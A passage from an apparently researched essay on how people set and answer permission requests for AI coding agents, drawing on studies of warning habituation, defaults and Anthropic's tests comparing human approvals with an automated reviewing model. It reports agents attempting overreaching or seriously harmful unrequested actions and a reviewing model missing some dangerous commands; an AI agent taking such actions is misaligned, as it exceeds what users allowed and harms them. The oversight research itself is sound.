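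In the main experiment, 372 students chose among products that differed on two attributes. The calculators, for example, offered either more functions or a lower risk of needing repair. Simonson varied the alternatives so that the same product was the middle option for some students and an extreme one for others. Students chose a calculator with 16 functions and a 3% repair risk 26% of the time when it was at one end of the range and 48% of the time when it was in the middle. Across 11 products, being in the middle raised a product's share by an average of 17.5 percentage points, and nine of the increases were statistically significant.

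In some of the tests, the effect remained even when the option that made a product look like a compromise was listed but unavailable. The share of students choosing one calculator battery rose from 40% to 66% when a more extreme battery that they couldn't buy put it in the middle. Telling students that classmates would evaluate their choices barely changed the size of the effect in this experiment.

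Later research broadly supports the effect. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental observations and found a robust tendency to avoid extreme options. *Where are the context effects?*, which covers 23 papers and 29,538 observations, found that adding a new option reliably makes the one that becomes the middle more popular relative to its existing rival, but only weakly raises its share of all choices. If this holds for permissions, adding "never" to a list of "allow" and "ask" would make "ask" more popular relative to "allow", but would not necessarily lead many more people to choose "ask" overall.

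The compromise effect probably doesn't explain most of the "ask" rules. "Ask" made up 81% of the choices, and subtracting Simonson's average effect of 17.5 points still leaves about 64%. This comparison is rough because choosing a permission rule is different from choosing a product such as a calculator. "Ask" is also an unusual compromise because it gives the agent an intermediate amount of freedom but takes more of the user's attention than either of the other options.

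A simple experiment could measure how much people favor "ask" because it is the middle option. As *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) points out, a choice between two options has no extremes to avoid. A researcher could offer one group only "allow" and "ask" and another group all three settings, then check whether people choose "ask" more often relative to "allow" when "never" is available. Yan's participants had all three settings both times they chose, so a preference for the middle option could have affected their earlier answers as well as their rules.

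An ask rule, whatever the reason for it, let people depart from what they had said before. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to the matching question at the start, then written an ask rule that sent the overreach action back to them. They approved the action in 24 of those cases, and 17 of the 35 people involved did so at least once. These approvals broke no rule, since "ask" had left the decision open. People may also have had good reasons to approve, since the earlier question about spending concerned an unspecified "optional add-on or pass", while the request was for $12 of travel insurance. But any participants who chose "ask" expecting to refuse such requests later were often wrong.

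### Rules people wrote in earlier systems

Researchers found the same reluctance to set permissions in advance well before AI agents, when they studied how people share files at home. For *Access control for home data sharing*, Mazurek, Arsenault and colleagues (2010) interviewed 33 people in 15 households. Participants' ideal rules were complex and depended on several factors at once, and writing them beforehand was often not enough. Many participants had improvised their own protections, which did not always work.

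*Exploring reactive access control* (2011) tested an alternative that doesn't require owners to foresee every case. When somebody tries to open a file that the current rules block, the system asks the owner, who can grant access and change the rule immediately. Participants used a simulated version for a week and answered requests as they arrived. Their decisions often depended on the situation in ways that were hard to specify in advance, which supported asking owners at the time of the request, although the approach also had clear disadvantages.

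People had social reasons for liking these requests. A summary of the wider research project on Grantome, a database of research grants, reports that users liked methods that kept them aware and in control and preserved the custom of asking for and granting permission. It's less clear that people feel the same about requests from software, and a cousin who asks to see holiday photos is unlikely to make 18 requests in a day. The reactive system also differed from most of Yan's ask rules because it asked only when an existing rule would have refused access, whereas an ask rule for spending money covers routine purchases, such as the ordinary ride, as well as unusual ones, such as the lounge pass.

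Facebook is a case where people do rely on fixed settings. In late 2010, Madejski, Johnson and Bellovin, in *A Study of Privacy Settings Errors in an Online Social Network*, compared the settings of 65 Columbia University students with what the students wanted to share. For each of 12 kinds of information, such as posts about alcohol, religion or family, the students said whether each of four groups should be able to see it: friends, friends of friends, members of their network and strangers. This gave 48 intentions per person.

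A program then searched the student's posts for keywords and used four test profiles, one for each audience, to check which posts each audience could see. Wherever a setting seemed to contradict an intention, the student looked at the post and said whether the setting was a mistake. This step matters because a keyword search alone would have flagged many harmless posts.

All 65 students confirmed at least one mistake in their settings, and the total was 1,191, about 18 each. In 778 cases a post was visible to people the student had wanted to hide it from, and in the other 413 it was hidden from people who should have seen it. Yet 95% had said beforehand that their settings reflected their attitude to privacy. Nearly all of them had also taken care to remove their names from photos that showed behaviour they didn't want to be associated with.

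Even after seeing their mistakes, the students planned no action on 76% of the confirmed cases, and only 58% of students said they would fix at least one. Some may have found the settings too much trouble, but others may not have cared much about the intentions they had stated earlier in the study. Patil, Schlegel and colleagues (2014) similarly followed 35 people who shared their location and found that a disclosure that departed from someone's settings did not always violate their privacy. Counting every mismatch as a failure therefore exaggerates how badly people write rules.

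More recent work found much the same as the 2010 study, whose student sample might tell us little about today's users. In *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*, Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025) asked 195 US users what they expected 18 of their settings to be, then used a browser extension to read the actual settings. Everyone was wrong about at least one setting, and the average was 5.74, counting "I don't know" as wrong. People often thought their settings were stricter than they were. For instance, many believed that only they could look up their profile by phone number, when their friends or everyone could.

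Lowens and colleagues measured whether people knew their settings, not whether they had chosen them badly. They could not tell which settings a person had ever changed, and Facebook's defaults were often more open than people expected. They also describe a 2011 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that the settings of 200 Facebook users matched their expectations only 37% of the time. The mismatches almost always exposed content to more people than the users expected.

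A wrong setting on Facebook is easy to miss because the user sees no sign when a stranger reads a post. An ask rule has an advantage over a fixed rule here because it brings each case to the user's attention. In Yan's experiment, though, people often approved the requests they were shown. People who doubt they can write good rules have a reason to choose "ask", but they also need to be able to give good answers.

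Madejski and colleagues partly blamed how Facebook organised its settings. The site grouped them by type of content, such as photos, events and status updates, while the students cared about subjects. A student who wants to hide anything about drinking from strangers gets little help from a setting for photos. The same problem arises when agents attach rules to tools. Yan's four categories were meant to avoid this by describing what an action does, regardless of the tool.

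For the experiment, Yan assigned each of the 18 actions to a category by hand. A real product would have to sort actions automatically, so Yan also built a program that uses a Claude model to label what each tool can do, based on its name, description and list of inputs. On 100 tools that the model had not seen before, its main label matched the human reviewers' label 90% of the time. It was less consistent with ambiguous tools. When Yan ran it ten times on each of ten difficult ones, five received different action labels from one run to the next.

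Such errors matter most for the firm rules that participants rarely wrote. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Asking the user when the model was unsure cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The remaining misses came from wrong labels in which the model was confident. In those cases, an agent could delete a file without asking a user who had written "never delete anything".

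## What people do when they are asked again and again

Most of the rules in Yan's experiment were set to "ask", so their protection depended on how people answered. No participant had to answer more than 18 requests, but a coding agent can send its user dozens or hundreds in a day, most of them about harmless commands. People respond differently to later requests than to early ones.

One reason is habituation, which Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, define as a decreased response to repeated stimulation. People don't decide to habituate. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas fell sharply after only the second exposure and kept falling.

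A user can also decide not to read, because the requests have always been harmless and reading takes time. Either way, an observer sees a quick click on "Allow". But someone who has decided not to read should start reading again when the stakes rise, for example when the agent moves from a test folder to a company's live database. Changing only the look of the warning should make no difference to this person, because the danger and the effort of reading stay the same.

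Yet changing a warning's appearance does help. Anderson and colleagues designed a "polymorphic" warning, which varies its appearance, and people habituated to it much less than to an ordinary one. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found the same advantage on each day of a five-day experiment. In the 2018 study, Vance and colleagues followed users in the field for three weeks. Users heeded standard permission warnings much less over time, but with varied warnings the decline was slower and users kept most of their caution. This is good evidence that people don't simply decide to stop reading, although a sensible user might also suspect a new problem when a warning looks different.

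*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a review of this research, reports that attention recovers after a break from warnings and that habituation can carry over from one system to another. A person may therefore already be used to clicking "Allow" when a new agent sends its first request.

### Warnings before AI agents

Android once showed users a list of an app's permissions when they installed it. Felt, Ha and colleagues (*Android Permissions*, 2012) asked 308 Android users online whether they had looked at the list the last time they installed an app, and 17.5% said yes. Because people may exaggerate their caution, the researchers also watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones, without revealing an interest in security. Of the 24 people they counted, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and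 ten had never noticed it.

Three of the ten who knew about the list volunteered that they used to read it but had stopped. Another participant used to worry about apps that requested the phone's location, but stopped worrying because so many did. This may be habituation, or the reasonable conclusion that a request from nearly every app reveals little about any one of them.

Reading the list of permissions would not have protected most people. Only eight of 302 respondents correctly answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed. One permission, "directly call phone numbers", appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 35% correctly said that it let an app place calls, but 32% thought it let the app charge their credit card. People who said they read permissions got only 30% of answers correct, compared with 19% for the rest.

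In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied a consent dialog in 12 ways and showed it to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording, and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary, made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. Böhme and Köpsell think years of licence agreements had trained them to do so. If they are right, people may also blindly accept an agent's request that looks like an ordinary "OK" box.

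These results encouraged a belief that people ignore all warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested it with usage data from people who had agreed to share it, covering 25.4 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. They counted how often users continued to the site despite the warning:

| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
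| Site may be stealing passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings. The malware and phishing warnings were almost always correct, while a certificate warning often meant only that the site's owner had set something up badly. People seem to have learned which warnings to take seriously.

Part of the gap between the browsers' approval rates for certificate warnings may come from how often each one asked. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, but Chrome asked again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who turns back from one faulty site and continues past the warning to another nine times. Firefox would record one approval in two warnings, or 50%, and Chrome nine in ten, or 90%, for the same behaviour. An agent that repeats its questions will likewise have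 a higher approval rate than one that remembers the answers.

Akhawe and Felt also found signs of fatigue. The most common certificate error made up 56% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and users continued past 82% of those warnings. Expired certificates made up 18%, and users continued past 57% of those. Users clicked through about half of the most common warnings within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Surprise may also explain the difference, since a certificate often expires on a site that worked the day before, which may prompt people to read the warning. Requiring an extra click didn't seem to deter users. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome users dismissed theirs more often.

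### When ignoring a warning is rational

*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that users are often right to ignore security advice because following it burdens them more than the attacks do. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. Averaged over all users, the loss is six minutes a year, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes each user longer than that wastes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

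Certificate warnings were Herley's clearest case. Phishing sites hardly ever used certificates, so they didn't trigger the warnings, and Herley could find no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm. People who read the warnings carefully had only lost time. Herley thought security experts were wrong to weigh the effort against the worst possible outcome rather than the usual one, as users did.

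Under Herley's test, a precaution must cost less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. This is the earlier break-even condition for asking, without the term for mistaken refusals. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and would cost the user $500, a user who catches every harmful one saves an average of 5 cents per request. If the user's time is worth $30 an hour, that justifies up to six seconds of reading per request, which may be too little to understand a long command. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, it justifies up to a minute.

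Herley's argument that users can reasonably ignore security advice is weaker for agents than for bank fraud. It relied partly on the fact that American banks usually refunded stolen money, and users have no similar protection when an agent deletes a database. Users also can't tell how common harmful requests are. Approving requests without checking them may have been sensible for months and become a mistake on the day the agent reads a web page containing a prompt injection.

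### What a 97% approval rate can show

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve commands without reviewing them.

Some probably do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. But the approval rate can't show how common this is. In the earlier notation, where *h* is the share of harmful requests, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of harmless requests that the user refuses,

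approval rate = (1−h)(1−f) + h(1−d)

When *h* is small, the detection rate hardly affects the result. Three invented users show the problem:

| User | Harmful requests | Detection rate | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, has a reliable agent | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Reads everything, has a careless agent | 30 in 1,000 | 100% | 0% | 97% |
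| Misses all harm, sometimes refuses for other reasons | 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 3% | 97% |

The most careful user, who has the most reliable agent, has the highest approval rate. The other two users have the same rate, even though one catches every harmful action and the other catches none. The published figure also omits all actions that ran without a request because the user had saved an allow rule or turned requests off.

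To measure the detection rate, a researcher has to show people a request that is known to be harmful and count the refusals.

### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic tested how people respond to a dangerous permission request before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage. Anthropic also ran auto mode's reviewing model on the same commands.

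The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the model blocked 937, or 89%. The model blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the model allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Model allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

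If either the tester or the model could have stopped a command by refusing it, together they would have stopped 943. Adding a person to the automated review would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the model blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the model's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

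This calculation describes people who answer every request. A person who sees only a few might pay more attention, but the testers weren't very alert even at the start. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habituation or fatigue during the session could explain that fall, but not why they approved about 83% early on. They may have brought a habit of approving from other tools, failed to understand the command, trusted the test environment or wanted to finish the job. The fall is a little uncertain because Anthropic didn't report how many testers saw the command at each stage, or whether the timing was random. People with long sessions may have differed from the others.

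Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the average can't show whether everyone would catch about one in seven or one person in seven would catch nearly all of them. In the second case, a careful minority would lose protection by handing the decision to the model. Anthropic had acknowledged this in its earlier post, which called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

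The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues in which 57 people met a certificate warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% continued, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another study, 46% of participants said they had clicked through a warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. As a rough correction, if 46% of the Anthropic testers who approved the command would have refused it on their own computers, the detection rate would rise from 13.6% to 53%, still well below the model's 89%.

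Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the study used commands chosen for the test. "Clearly dangerous" commands fairly test whether people are reading at all, but many real cases are less clear. When Turan had reviewers label 125 agent actions by risk, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's 89% may not hold for such cases either.

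For the earlier post, Anthropic tested the reviewing model on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted at the company, and it missed 17% of them. The examples came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. They show that people sometimes stop dangerous actions in real work, but because they were chosen this way, they can't be used to estimate how often people notice danger.

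The tester study also doesn't report the number of mistaken refusals. A reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%. In the earlier evaluation, the model blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's staff, so its score probably doesn't come from blocking everything.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to the two modes at random, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. In addition, a model rather than a person graded the harm.

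Outside commentators have mostly accepted the comparison with human reviewers. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the model let through. Willison also asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the tester experiment.

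### Why users reject plans more often than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole task and wait for approval before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests for individual actions. The same people can evidently be demanding, but the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure how well they spot danger in either.

Plans may be wrong more often. A developer can reject one because it uses the wrong software library or rewrites too much code, then ask for another version. That rejection may have nothing to do with harm. A developer has much less to disagree with in a request to run the project's tests, so users would reject more plans even if they read both equally well.

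Plans are also easier to understand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which compares approval designs, rates plans and previews of file changes as the most informative. Most requests in products show a raw one-line command, the least informative form. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. That example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of them, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

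*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of how easy a request is to understand. A user might let an agent read a customer list and send email, but forbid it to send customer data outside the company. A request to send an email then looks ordinary unless the user remembers what the agent read earlier. In a user study, one display explained what the action would lead to, and another gave the same evidence as a log. People who saw the explanation approved fewer unsafe actions, understood them better and decided faster. The sample was too small to establish how much the explanation changed approval rates.

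Better information doesn't guarantee a good decision, even when people pay attention. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but they didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others.

A user may also see only one plan at the start of a task but dozens of commands after it, so habituation is less likely to set in with plans. The stakes are harder to compare. A bad plan can waste an afternoon, which the user will probably notice, while one bad command can delete a month's work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A developer who approves a command that leaks a password may never learn of the mistake, and so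 has no reason to read the next request more carefully.

Usage data can't separate these explanations because plans and commands differ in all these ways at once. Researchers could show some users a harmful step, such as deleting the only backup, within a plan and show others the same step as a single command. They could also vary how clearly the request describes the step and how many harmless requests come before it. If people caught the deletion equally often in both forms when the wording and number of earlier requests were the same, the 39% would mostly reflect how often users want a different plan.

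## How defaults shape what people permit

Users answer permission requests, or write rules to avoid them, only when the agent's settings leave the decision to the user. Often users have never changed those settings, so the defaults apply. People choose an option more often when it is the default, which researchers call the default effect.

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) measured how defaults affect online consent. They asked 277 members of a web panel whether they would accept invitations to more health surveys. Each person saw one of four checkboxes, worded either "Notify me" or "Do NOT notify me" and either empty or already ticked. A second experiment gave 235 people "yes" and "no" buttons instead. Some saw neither button preselected and had to pick one to finish the questionnaire.

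| Wording | Agreed when the default was no contact | Agreed with no default | Agreed when the default was contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, "Notify me" | 48.2% | – | 73.8% |
| First experiment, "Do NOT notify me" | 69.2% | – | 96.3% |
| Second experiment, "Notify me" | 59.9% | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Second experiment, "Do NOT notify me" | 44.2% | 70.8% | 76.9% |

The most striking comparison, 48.2% agreement against 96.3%, changes both the wording and the default. With the wording held constant, making contact the default raised agreement by 26 to 33 points in all four comparisons. The wording "Do NOT notify me" raised agreement by more than 20 points in the first experiment but lowered it by 12 to 18 points in the second. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that education or years of internet use made people less susceptible to the wording or the default.

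### Why people keep a default

There are three usual explanations for why people keep defaults, which Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call ease, endorsement and endowment. Keeping the default takes less effort than thinking about the alternatives and changing it. People may also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Or they may treat it as something they already have, so changing it feels like a loss, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

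If effort helps explain why people keep defaults, they should rely on defaults more when they are short of time. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments and four pilots that tested this. Defaults that favoured the desired action had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly, and little or no advantage when they had longer. A developer who sees a settings notice at the start of a working session is probably more like the people who had to decide quickly.

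If people read a default as advice, it should work less well when they distrust the adviser. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Tannenbaum and colleagues that found this.

The endowment explanation predicts that a starting point will matter even when switching is easy. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) gave shoppers at a mall either a $10 gift card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked their purchases to their names, then offered to swap it for the other card. Of the shoppers who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, passing up $2 for privacy. Only 9.7% of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

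Other shoppers chose between the two cards without being given one beforehand. Of these, 42.2% chose the anonymous card when it was mentioned first and 26.7% when it was mentioned second. Swapping cards took only a moment, so effort explains little of the gap between 52.1% and 9.7%. Endorsement is harder to rule out, because some shoppers may have assumed that the researchers had a reason for giving them the card they got.

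Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to compare the three explanations across the literature. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each one. Defaults had larger effects in studies that scored high on endorsement or endowment, but the score for ease made no difference. This is weak evidence against the ease explanation, because the effort of opting out hardly varied between studies. Outside the laboratory, that effort can vary a great deal. Chile, for example, at first let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, then began to require a notarised statement.

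### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. In yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by an average of 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. Defaults had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 datasets, no clear effect in ten and the reverse effect in two. They worked best in consumer choices and less well in environmental ones.

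An average like this is too high if journals reject studies that find no effect. The 2019 analysis checked for this and concluded that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about a broader collection in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalysed more than 200 publications on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented, and their correction cut the average effect from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the researchers judged the evidence inconclusive.

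Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide many real effects. The correction assumes that true effects are spread evenly around their average, which implies many unpublished studies in which nudges backfired, and those studies may not exist. Even under the type of model Maier and colleagues used, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

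Neither average predicts the effect of a particular default. Larger replications of the original experiments are a better guide. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) reports one with 1,920 Americans. In an imaginary organ-donor registration, 73.5% agreed to donate when donation was the default and 62.5% when it was not. The 11-point gap was real but far smaller than the 40-point gap in the original study.

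The survey-invitation experiment from 2002 did not replicate. In the replication, 60.5% agreed to be contacted when contact was the default and 61.1% when it was not. The wording mattered far more, with 91.7% agreeing under "Notify me" and 28.9% under "Do NOT notify me". Confusion may explain much of that gap. The "Do NOT notify me" page first asked whether people were interested in being notified, then put "yes" and "no" buttons under those words, so answering "yes" to the question counted as a refusal. Under the clearer wording, nearly everyone agreed whatever the default, so the default could have made little difference.

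Pensions offer better evidence about choices with money at stake. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared employees of a large American company before and after it began enrolling new staff in its retirement plan automatically, without changing the plan's economic terms. Automatic enrolment more than doubled participation among new employees, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*, and many also kept the default contribution and investment fund, often missing part of the employer's matching payments. Madrian and Shea attribute this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice.

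The effect shrinks over a longer period. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after nine firms introduced automatic savings policies with 55,937 hired in the year before. Projecting from first-year behaviour, as early research had encouraged, suggested that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income. The full calculation gave 0.6%, because employees without automatic enrolment gradually caught up, and many people left their jobs early or cashed out their savings when they left.

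People also often rejected a default that came up repeatedly. Some retirement plans raise an employee's contribution every year unless the employee objects. Across 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% the third, whereas earlier research had found acceptance of about 85%. Choi and colleagues suspect that employees in their sample noticed each increase more than those in the earlier research did.

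Users notice some agent defaults more often than others. If they must approve every command, the interruptions make them aware of the inconvenience all day. If a model decides what to allow, users rarely notice when it wrongly allows something, so they have fewer occasions to reconsider the default.

### Consent on websites and phones

European law tries to prevent defaults from counting as consent. In its 2019 Planet49 judgment, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that visitors must actively agree to cookies, the small files websites use to recognise them, so a pre-ticked box is not valid consent.

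Websites can steer how people respond to consent notices. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) varied the cookie notice on a German shopping site for more than 80,000 visitors. The notice's position on the screen affected whether people responded, and highlighted buttons and preselected options strongly affected what they chose. The researchers estimated that if sites asked about each purpose separately and preselected nothing, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively allow third-party cookies. Many of the rest would not necessarily object to these cookies, since ignoring the notice counts as refusal under that default.

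In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens et al. (2020) examined consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. They also tested different designs on 40 people. Moving the "reject" button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though no option counted as preselected under the law. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. An agent's permission request can bias users toward consent in the same way if "Allow" takes one click and "Refuse" takes three.

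iPhone tracking permissions allow a comparison between a default and a direct question. Apps could once track people across other companies' apps unless the user found the setting that prevented it. Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask first. Analytics firms' estimates of the share of people who agree range from about a quarter to about a half, partly because some firms count only people who saw the question, while others include those who had turned off all such requests.

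Users could set cookie consent once in the browser, as a standing rule, instead of answering on every site. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring websites to respect that choice. A California law passed in October 2025 requires browsers to offer, from 2027, a similar setting that tells sites not to sell or share the user's data. These measures would spare people many consent banners, but they would also make the browser's default much more important.

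### Requiring people to choose

A company can also set no default and require an answer. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a firm that made new employees say whether they wanted to join its retirement plan. Enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative. After three months, employees had reached a pattern of saving that would otherwise have taken 30 months to develop. Many had apparently wanted to save but kept putting it off.

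Carroll and colleagues also concluded that requiring a choice is best when people procrastinate and their needs differ widely, because no single default would fit most of them and they would be slow to correct a bad one. A default is better when most people need the same thing, or when they understand too little to choose well.

Users of agents plausibly meet both conditions for a required choice. A developer experimenting in an empty folder and one working on a hospital's database need different settings, and both may put off changing them. But they may also lack the knowledge to choose well. Yan's participants, who had to choose every rule themselves, mostly chose "ask" and then approved most of the overreaching requests they saw, so requiring people to choose a rule doesn't ensure careful answers later.

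An agent could let users choose their permission settings after a week of use instead of at installation. New users don't yet know how often the agent will request permission or for what, so the choice would be much easier later.

### When Claude Code changed its default

Anthropic's change to Claude Code in 2026 shows how such a decision works in practice. Originally, the agent asked by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automated review in March as an option for some customers, and on July 10 the company made it available to all. In August, it announced that automated review would become the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans, citing its finding that the reviewing model stopped more dangerous commands than people did. What happened next depended on what the user had done before:

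| User's situation in August | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| Had never set a default mode | New sessions began in auto mode, with a notice |
| Had saved a different default | Claude Code might ask once whether to switch |
| Belonged to a team whose administrator had set the default | No change |
| Used an Enterprise plan, the programming interface or an outside cloud provider | Auto mode stayed optional for the time being |

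On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would receive an email before the change reached their organisations. Anyone who declined a one-time question kept their existing setting, according to Anthropic. The company later extended the new default to every plan, but organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode.

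Respecting saved settings protects people who have made a choice, but not those who were happy with the old default. A developer who liked approving each command had no reason to save that preference, because Claude Code already worked that way. Their settings file looks the same as that of someone who had never thought about it, and Anthropic moved both to the new default.

All three explanations for the default effect suggest that users will tend to keep the new setting. Switching away from it takes little effort, though the amount varies. In the terminal, one keyboard shortcut switches a session from auto mode to Manual, but a user who wants every session to start in Manual has to change a settings file. In Manual mode, requests to approve a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so users are repeatedly offered the switch. Users in auto mode have to remember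 that Manual exists.

The change is also an endorsement, since Anthropic presented auto mode as safer and published evidence for this. Users have some reason to follow this advice, because the company can measure dangerous commands across many people and an individual can't. But the advice concerns the average user, and Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Makers also disagree about the default, since OpenAI's Codex still sent its permission requests to the user by default when Michael and Roesner tested it.

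In July, switching to auto mode would have meant giving up control over each command. By September the endowment effect had reversed, and users would have had to give up uninterrupted work to switch to Manual mode.

### What keeping a default reveals

Suppose that 90% of users keep automated review after the change. This need not mean that 90% want it. Let *a* be the share who would pick it if they had to choose, and *s* the probability that a person switches when the default isn't what they want. The share using automated review is then

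1 − s(1−a) when it is the default, and s·a when manual approval is the default

When automated review is the default and 90% of users keep it, the share who want it depends on how many dissatisfied users switch. That share is 90% if all of them switch, 50% if one in five does, and zero if one in ten does.

Data from both defaults can narrow this down. If *s* is the same for everyone, the difference between the two shares equals 1 − s, which gives *s* and then *a*. Goldin and Reck (2020) develop this approach in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*. The experiments described above allow a rough test of it, because they also included people who had to choose without a default:

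| Choice | Estimate of *a* from the two defaults | Actual share with no default |
|---|---|---|
| More surveys, "Notify me" (Johnson and colleagues, second experiment) | 85% | 88.5% |
| More surveys, "Do NOT notify me" (same experiment) | 66% | 70.8% |
| Organ donation (Chandrashekar and colleagues) | 70% | 69.7% |
| Anonymous gift card (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein) | 17% | 26.7% or 42.2% |

The first three estimates come close, though the two from 2002 rest on only about 40 people per version. The gift-card estimate is far off. The method assumes that a default affects whether people act on their preferences, but not the preferences themselves. That assumption fails when holding a card makes it more attractive. Even the order of the options can then change the answer, so no single number describes how many people "really" want privacy.

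Anthropic could make this calculation for Claude Code. For five weeks in July and August, auto mode was available to everyone while manual approval was still the default. Using invented figures, if 30% of users had chosen auto mode by the end of that period and 90% use it now, *s* would be 0.4 and *a* would be 75%. The company appears not to have published either share, or how many of the users it moved to auto mode have switched back.

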